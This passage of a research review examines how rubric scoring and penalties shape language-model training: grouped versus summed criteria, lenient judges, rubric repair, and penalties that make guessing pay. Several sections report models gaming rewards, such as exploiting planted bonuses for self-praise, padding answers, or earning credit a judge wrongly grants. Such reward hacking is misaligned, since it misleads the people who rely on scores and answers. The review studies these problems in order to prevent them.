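One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Grouping makes it harder to compensate for missing the emergency, because the answer has to complete whole groups. But an answer that completes the other three groups still scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75.

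| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped in their original words | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| The same groups, each marked from 0 to 3 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the sum lost, without giving up coverage. Grouping the criteria in their original words recovers 8.9, which is strong evidence that the way of combining them matters. It is much weaker evidence for strict all-or-nothing groups, because partial marks within each group did equally well. So did a judge who read the whole checklist and gave one mark, as in the early experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points separately.

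All of them remain far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to points still being added across groups. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, still more than three times the original length. The untrained model is not clearly better overall, since its cautious answers left out much of what the other physicians' criteria required. Of the two judges that saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the clear cases, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

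### Strict rules and weak signals

Real training methods also use the veto that put Y ahead of X. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or meets two only partly, gets a reward of zero. Models trained this way improved more than models trained only on automatically checked answers, but the method differed in several other ways, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the veto. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, limits the veto to one part of the score. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty on that part, but the other parts still count.

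The main objection to strict rules, as with all-or-nothing grading of a single problem, is that they leave the model with less to learn from. If a model meets each of ten criteria half the time and the criteria are split into two groups of five, 60% of batches of eight answers would contain no completed group. In a version of ProRubric with a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, and coverage fell to 33.5. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that a hit-or-miss reward on a document-retrieval task left only 6.5% of batches with any difference between answers.

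*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) therefore rewards the share of criteria met, on tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. But a steady signal can reward the wrong things. In the retrieval study, a reward that varied more often but used no expert criteria did little to improve the results. And in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which covers following complicated instructions, the strictest reward worked best. Models scored 58.1 when only a perfect answer earned a point, 53.6 when they earned the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mixture of the two. The test favoured perfect answers, which may explain part of the difference. Favouring them is reasonable there, because each criterion is something the user explicitly asked for.

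Strict rules are also vulnerable to mistakes by the judge. Suppose a judge, like the stronger one in the first section, gets 92% of criteria right, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all five criteria in a group would then pass only 66% of the time.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a compromise for criteria that depend on each other. Credit for using evidence, for example, makes little sense if the answer gets the underlying facts wrong. For a criterion with one such condition, they calculate

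adjusted score = original score × (c + (1 − c) × r)

Here c is the judge's confidence that the condition holds, and r is the share of the credit that remains if the condition fails. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the use of evidence but is only 0.1 confident that the facts are right. If r is 0.2, the credit for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. It would be the full 0.9 under a simple sum and zero under a strict rule.

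In their HealthBench experiment, the model trained on a plain sum scored 56.7, the one trained with strict conditions 54.6, and the one trained with the softer rule 62.9. In 300 human-labelled cases, the softer rule kept 65% of the credit that answers deserved, while the strict rule kept 23%. This is the best evidence against replacing sums with all-or-nothing rules. It is less relevant to a veto on one decisive criterion. False zeros are rarer there because the judge has only one chance to make a mistake, and the developer may accept some of them to avoid rewarding X.

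### Tasks where addition did less harm

Adding up points did the most harm in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the training in three other fields and scored the answers on four general questions: whether they deal with the main request first, suit the user, avoid padding, and separate what they can support from what is uncertain. The last two columns show how much credit the summed score gave two kinds of edit before training.

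| Field | Change after training on a sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Science criteria usually require a derivation or a specific result, so naming things earned no points. The model could still gain points by adding correct but unrequested material, and its answers became less focused. Answers to writing tasks improved, even though adding up points rewarded extra detail almost as much there as in medicine. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the model may have worked the new material into its text instead of adding it at the end. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others and included penalties, so the comparison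 cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effects of rubric length and penalties.

Adding up points has a clear advantage when an answer is meant to be broad. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the sum-trained 4B model scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1, partly because ProRubric's answers left out some less common research methods. A reader who wants a survey of ten methods gets most of the benefit from nine, but a patient who needs an ambulance gets very little from an answer that gives nine other facts and doesn't mention calling one. A rubric author can therefore start by asking whether the other items would still be useful if one were missing.

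### Crediting what an answer seems to mean

Graders can also give credit for what an answer leaves unstated. A teacher who sees a correct conclusion may assume that the student knew the missing step, and give the mark for it. This assumption is often right, because people leave out what seems obvious to them, and the teacher can ask if in doubt. In training, however, such generosity removes the incentive to be explicit. If the judge gives the same credit for hinting at a warning as for stating it, the model won't learn from that criterion to state it.

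Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much false credit a lenient judge gives as training continues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in medicine and in science, once with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers to 300 test prompts using the same rubrics. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

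| Field | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Stronger judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things that no member of the panel could find in the answers. This share rose in the same way for models two and four times larger, but it did not rise under the stronger judge.

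The two judges had looked fairly similar on a fixed set of answers. When checked against human experts, the stronger judge scored about 80 out of 100 in both medicine and science, and the weaker one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But in training, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many false credits. A modest difference in accuracy can matter far more in training, where a model has thousands of chances to find the judge's mistakes.

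The researchers found two common types of false credit besides the partly met requirements described in the first section. The examples here are made up.

| What the judge accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a diagnosis and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the diagnosis |
| Something implied or left unsupported | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
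| Something related | 29.4% | The criterion asks about a particular drug interaction, and the answer discusses interactions in general |

Crediting an answer for something it only implies is the mistake closest to charitable reading, while crediting it for something related looks more like carelessness. The comparison with human charity is an interpretation, because all of these judges are language models. Their instructions were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. A model may give the credit because it matches words or topics, without forming any view of what the answer meant. Human raters might make different mistakes, or make the same ones out of kindness.

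Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness in the reward by adding a bonus for a harmless-looking feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. The model came to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In a task about following instructions, it exploited the bonus for certain words by step 116 and the bonus for self-praise only by step 478. It tended to discover a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. A grader's charity probably rewards a feature of this kind, since an answer that hints at the right advice is usually better than one that misses the subject, so a model might learn to rely on charity quite early.

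A stricter judge still scores only the criteria in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

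Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the missing penalties caused the reversal, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. One of the later paper's experiments suggests that both are partly right. Adding a criterion to every rubric for whether the answer kept to the question and suited the person asking raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 when points were summed. ProRubric reached 36.8 without that criterion and 43.1 with it. The new criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so the gain would probably be smaller on a different test. Even so, improving both the list of criteria and the way they were combined worked better than improving either alone.

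### Follow-through marks

Mathematics examiners often give a more careful kind of generous credit. Suppose a candidate has to calculate the volume of a tank and then how long a pump takes to fill it. The volume is 12 cubic metres and the pump delivers 2 cubic metres a minute, so the answer is 6 minutes. A candidate who calculates the volume as 10 and then correctly divides by 2 gets 5 minutes. They lose the mark for the volume, but many exam boards still award the mark for the time. The boards call this a follow-through mark, because the examiner follows the wrong number through the rest of the working.

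A follow-through mark gives credit only for work on the page, unlike charitable reading, which gives credit for something that is absent. The examiner can check the work by repeating the calculation with the candidate's own number. The candidate still loses a mark for the original mistake. Without follow-through, the candidate could lose every later mark because of one slip, and in training the update would then discourage a sound method because of an arithmetic mistake.

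These marks are safe only if a mistake does not make the rest of the problem easier. Suppose the first step is worth 1 point and the remaining steps 6. If a model completes the rest 40% of the time after getting the first step right, its expected score from a correct start is 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 points. If a certain wrong number in the first step makes the rest so simple that the model completes it 95% of the time, its expected score from that wrong start is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 points. With these points, the wrong start has the higher expected score whenever it raises the chance of completing the rest by more than about 17 percentage points (1/6).

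The grader also has to consider who will use the result. If a model reads a child's weight as 81 kilograms instead of 18 and then correctly applies a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, it recommends 810 milligrams instead of 180. The multiplication is right, but a parent who followed the recommendation would give the child an overdose. Lv and colleagues' rule would remove most of the credit here, because the value of the later step depends on the earlier one. Follow-through suits exercises meant to teach a method. The rubric also needs a veto on a wrong result when somebody will act on the final number.

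### Repairing a rubric before training

A rubric author can look for undeserved points by trying to write a bad answer that earns them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One language model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses a point. The cycle runs up to seven times.

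In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location. Across nine sets of paired answers, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics. When the model only described possible weaknesses, without writing the bad answers, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement did not come from adding many criteria.

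The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small models. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatic ways of writing rubrics. They led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests the models had not simply learned to write longer answers. The method depends on a language model to recognise defects, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

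Fixing individual criteria can make compensation worse. Yang and colleagues require each criterion to check a single thing. This helps with the most common false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where the judge accepted half of a double requirement. But if a rubric writer splits "gives the diagnosis and the reason for it" into two criteria, an answer with only the diagnosis earns half the points even when the judge applies the criteria correctly. The writer can keep the criteria separate for judging and group them again when calculating the score.

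Yang and colleagues' search would also miss answer X, because they count an attack as successful only if the bad answer gets full marks, and X gets 0.9. Their method finds what a rubric has left out, but not a criterion that the rubric includes and a model can fail and still score well. To find such criteria, a rubric's author could take a very good answer, delete the decisive advice, and check whether it still outscores a plain answer that gets the decision right.

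## Wrong answers, guesses and admitting ignorance

Many rubrics give zero for both a wrong answer and a missing one. Two ideas about fairness support this: an honest attempt should not score below a blank page, and "I don't know" deserves no credit because it contains no answer. Both seem reasonable for a pupil, but a model trained on scores that follow both will learn to guess whenever it doesn't know.

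Human graders may refuse credit for admitting ignorance even when their instructions allow for it. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". A sensible reply is to ask which chief, and the scoring rules had a separate category for such replies. Yet the two raters, who also co-wrote the study, marked many of them as incorrect, including all 19 that both raters had scored. Their close agreement hid the mistake, and the team later moved 247 replies into the right category. Two raters are too few to establish how common this habit is.

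### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining (saying "I don't know") scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the penalty. If the model has a chance p of being right, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
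|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the grader also gives a tenth of a point for trying, even a guess that cannot be right scores more than an honest "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains on all 40.

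| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if L = 0 | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The two models have the same knowledge, but the one that guesses scores higher on accuracy and gives its users 36 false answers. A penalty of 1/9 for each wrong answer would make their scores equal, which matches the formula because 10% of the guesses were right.

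In training, the same scores change how often the model guesses. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one hard question. Eight are guesses, one of them correct, and the other eight say "I don't know". The table shows each answer's score minus the group's average.

| Answer | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +0.94 | +1.38 |
| Each of the 7 wrong guesses | −0.06 | −0.63 |
| Each of the 8 abstentions | −0.06 | +0.38 |

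Without a penalty for wrong answers, the update discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly, and strongly encourages the one lucky guess. With a penalty of 1, the update encourages abstaining. The lucky guess still gets the largest push of any single answer, but the combined push against the seven wrong guesses is larger.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that scoring without penalties for wrong answers helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently. They trace the problem's origin to the stage when a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Under simplified assumptions, they show that if 20% of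 the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers then judge it on benchmarks that count abstaining as failure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

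Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the last column is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 would reverse the order.

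No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, in which benchmarks state the penalty in the question. For example, the instructions might be that right answers score 1 and wrong answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They want developers to add such instructions to benchmarks already on leaderboards, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

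When the instructions said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower in the ordinary test because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

A grader who dislikes negative marks can give credit for abstaining instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of L for wrong answers creates the same incentive as scoring wrong answers 0 and abstentions L/(1 + L). For L = 1, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Some people may find this fairer because an attempt never loses points, while others may object to giving points for ignorance. The choice makes no difference in GRPO, which subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so both sets of scores produce the same advantages.

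### Would developers choose the more careful model?

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would make a simple safeguard against hallucination more attractive to developers. The model answers a question twice and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
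|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who looks at accuracy would reject it. When the rule is stated, the check raises every score. But the middle column shows a different comparison, because a model told never to abstain can't use the check as designed. It picked the better of its two answers instead, which should help on any test of accuracy.

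The check also raised every model's score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalty is therefore enough to favour the check even when it is not stated. Stating the penalty lets the same model do well under several penalties, by guessing when wrong answers are not penalised and abstaining when the penalty is high.

The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still too rarely for how often they were wrong. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

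This experiment involved no training, so it concerns what developers would choose, not what a model would learn. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. A model that handles a stated penalty well might still misjudge the stakes when a user asks a question without stating a penalty.

Their three categories also leave out answers such as "I would guess 1912". Phrases like this could warn the reader, but Sadi and colleagues found that three quarters of the wrong answers in their study contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging was some indication of error, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often have been misled.

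### A benchmark with a penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models cannot search the web and are told to answer only if confident. The main score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A separate hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

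When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that always abstained would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation of the score. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with 36% accuracy because it more often abstained instead of giving a wrong answer.

Scores were much higher by late 2026, but Artificial Analysis removed easy questions that October, so old and new figures are not directly comparable. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54, with 58% of its answers right and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had a hallucination rate of 50%.

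Two other models show how much the ranking depends on the penalty. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy around the start of November, at 68%, and a main score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon answered only 48% of the questions correctly but also scored 46, because it got about 2% wrong while Fable got 22% wrong. The table recalculates their scores from these percentages.

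| Penalty (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 42 |

Someone who can check every answer would get more from Fable, and someone who can't would be safer with Argon. The last row may be unfair to Fable, because the model might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned a penalty of 3.

A developer can lower a model's hallucination rate without lowering its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had done so, cutting the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the rate rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

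The firm also counts AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in its overall ranking of models, so a developer whose model guesses less can now rise in a ranking that customers read. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's gain in the overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. Including the test partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, though the other eight tests can still outweigh it. These figures don't show how the companies trained their models, so they can't establish that a penalty during training caused the improvement.

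### Training a model to abstain

Researchers have also used these scores as training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods: TruthRL, which trains with a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. A fixed penalty makes the model equally cautious on every question. After training with L = 1, a model that is 60% sure should answer, whether the question is about a film or a drug dose. The paper instead trains one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

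The penalty sets the minimum confidence at which a model answers, so its average accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than that minimum. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. With a penalty of 1, it answers every question where that chance is above 50%, and 75% of its answers are right. To get 90% of answers right, a developer would need a threshold of 80%, which requires a penalty of 4 rather than the 9 that would set the threshold at 90%.

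Training with penalties can also make a model abstain on almost everything, as *KARL* (2026) found with fixed scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model starts out right on 30% of questions, answering scores −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining in general before the model has learned which questions it can answer. Once all the sampled answers to a question are "I don't know", the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have got it right.

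One remedy is to set the credit for abstaining separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. Before this stage of training, the researchers estimate how often the model gets each question right. Abstaining earns about 0.1 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time and about 0.9 on one it gets right 10% of the time. As with a fixed credit of 0.5, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model's success rate is above 50%, but the difference between the two is twice as large, which gives training a clearer signal.

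The estimates can become outdated, however. If the model's accuracy on a question rises from 10% to 60%, abstaining still earns about 0.9, so the model has an incentive to abstain even though it can now usually answer correctly. The method adjusts the credit when the model abstains too much or too little across a batch, which may reduce this problem but can't correct it for individual questions.

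A developer can also try several amounts of credit for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

### Penalties in school exams

Examiners faced the problem of guessing long before AI developers did. In a multiple-choice test with five options, a student who knows nothing will get about one question in five right. To cancel this out, examiners used a "correction for guessing":

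score = right answers − wrong answers / (number of options − 1)

On a question with five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then has an expected score of 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0, the same as a blank. A student who can rule out one option should still guess, because the chance of being right rises to 25% and the expected score to about 0.06 points.

The SAT, a test that many American universities use for admissions, had this quarter-point penalty until the College Board, which runs the test, removed it in 2016, so students should now answer every question. Other exams still give some credit for leaving a question blank. In the American Mathematics Competitions for older pupils, a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 25%.

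The formula does not transfer well to chatbots, because it was meant to remove luck from the score, not to prevent false answers. A question about somebody's birthday has 365 possible answers, so the penalty for a wrong one would be 1/364 of a point. A blind guess would then be worth zero on average, but a model that is 1% sure would still gain by answering. Nobody relies on what a student writes in an exam, while a chatbot's user might act on the answer. The penalty in AI training has to reflect that possible harm, which doesn't depend on the number of options.

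### Penalties and willingness to take risks

The best objection to penalties for wrong answers in exams is that scores then depend on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Suppose two students each narrow ten questions down to two of five options. With a quarter-point penalty, a student who guesses on all ten gains 3.75 points on average, while one who leaves them blank gains nothing, although both know the same amount.

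The economist Katherine Baldiga tested this in a 2014 experiment with history questions from SAT practice material. Without a penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the instructions described the task as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. The women were no less knowledgeable or confident than the men, and attitudes to risk explained only part of the difference. Students who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge.

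Katherine Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and David Klinowski found that when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance test, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

Penalties may still be justified in some exams despite this drawback. In 2010, María Paz Espinosa and Javier Gardeazabal modelled students who differed in both knowledge and caution. They concluded that penalties disadvantage cautious students, but that this effect is small compared with the random error that guessing adds to scores. Their argument concerns accuracy over a whole class, and a capable but cautious student could still lose a university place because of the penalty.

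Most of the objection does not apply to AI models. No model loses a university place, and a developer who trains with a penalty is deliberately trying to change the model's willingness to guess. A model's caution is also part of what users get, so it is reasonable to measure it, whereas a student's caution may be a lasting trait that an exam should not measure.

A weaker version of the objection does apply when people compare models. AA-Omniscience combines knowledge and caution in one number, as the tie between Fable and Argon shows, so readers also need the accuracy and the hallucination rate. Removing the penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this. The ordinary SimpleQA test put the cautious GPT-5-mini at a disadvantage, because the question gave no indication that wrong guesses carried no penalty.

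### Giving marks for confidence

A student who has narrowed five options down to two knows more than one who has no idea, but marking their answers right or wrong doesn't reliably show the difference. In 1965, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed ways of measuring such partial knowledge. In one of them, students assign a probability to every option and are scored on those probabilities.

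University College London has used a simpler version since the 1990s, when the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced confidence-based marking for medical students. The students choose a level of certainty along with each answer.

| Certainty | If right | If wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

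This scheme satisfies one of the two ideas about fairness, because an honest try at low certainty never scores below a blank, and it still penalizes confident mistakes. A model trained on it would also learn to guess on every question but label its guesses as uncertain. Those labels would mainly help users who read them.

Asking for an exact probability requires a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule for the peer graders' forecasts. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the same rule written as a penalty, (f − o)². Here f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

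p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The p(1 − p) part of the expected penalty comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The other part is zero only if f equals p, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One such rule gives a right answer points equal to the stated confidence, and a wrong answer points equal to 1 minus the confidence. The table compares this rule with the Brier score for a model that is right 70% of the time.

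| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected points under the other rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The other rule gives more points for high confidence in right answers and for low confidence in wrong ones, but a model would score best under it by always claiming to be certain.

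The Brier score alone would be a poor reward for training, because a model that gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from the actual success rate. A model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

Adding a point for being right fixes this. If a right answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty is always subtracted, an honest model with confidence p expects p − p(1 − p) = p². An absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with this reward and found that their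 stated confidence became much more accurate while their answers stayed about as good. Users can then decide how much confidence they need, so the developer doesn't have to choose one penalty for everybody.

### Errors and omissions in essays

All these rules require the grader to know which question the model answered or declined, but in an essay the writer chooses what to mention. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes how this freedom affected a national history assessment in which about 4,000 pupils wrote about the Battle of Hastings. The organisation, which runs school assessments, had an AI model pick out every factual claim in a sample of the essays and check whether it was true. Essays with more false claims had received higher marks on average.

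One of the best essays began by dating the battle to 14 February 1066 instead of 14 October. One of the worst contained no factual errors but was very short. Teachers and AI judges both preferred the essay with the wrong date. No More Marking's explanation is that ambitious pupils write more and so have more chances to make mistakes.

A strict rubric would take marks from the pupil who gave the wrong date but not from one who left the date out, even if neither knew it. No More Marking warns that teachers and pupils respond to such rubrics with short, defensive writing. If each false claim loses a point and true claims earn nothing, even a claim that is 90% likely to be true lowers the expected score by 0.1, so the safest choice is to make no claims.

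Giving points for true claims restores the guessing threshold. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, the writer should include only claims that are more than 75% likely to be true. But a grader who rewards every true claim will get padding, as in the medical answers that listed one condition after another. The grader should therefore give points only for facts the reader needs, but penalize any false claim.

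Artificial Analysis's test of legal work is stricter still. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. The test doesn't reward saying as little as possible, because a document that leaves out required content fails those criteria. This rule would be too strict for a pupil's essay, which misleads nobody, but it makes sense for a legal document because a client may rely on it.

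No More Marking prefers to leave facts out of the essay mark and test them in a separate quiz. Every pupil then has to answer the question about the date, so no one can hide not knowing it by writing about something else. The organisation suspects that the author of the better essay would also do better in the quiz, but it has not tested this. A developer can likewise turn the facts that a long answer should contain into short questions, so that the model has to give the date or admit that it doesn't know.

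## Credit for effort, sound method and luck

Scores based only on whether an answer is right leave out the work behind it. Careful work seems to deserve some credit even when the answer is wrong, and a careless answer that happens to be right seems to deserve less than full marks. Teachers have long adjusted grades for effort, and researchers have studied the results for over a century.

### Effort in school grades

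In *A Century of Grading Research*, Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues (2016) found that most teachers give "hodgepodge" grades, which combine achievement with effort, behaviour, improvement and attitude. In one survey of 107 middle and high school teachers, 90% counted effort, 75% counted attendance or participation and 40% counted classroom behaviour. Teachers in the same school often weighted these factors very differently.

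Teachers defend counting effort in grades as fair and good for motivation. Most believe that students who try should not fail, even if they do not learn. They also think grades should reflect habits that help learning, such as effort and participation, but not traits such as personality. Some use effort only to settle borderline grades.

Like Cahn, measurement specialists object that readers learn little from a grade that mixes effort with achievement. Many want schools to report work habits separately, but Brookhart and colleagues found that even teachers who had decided to grade only achievement sometimes counted effort.

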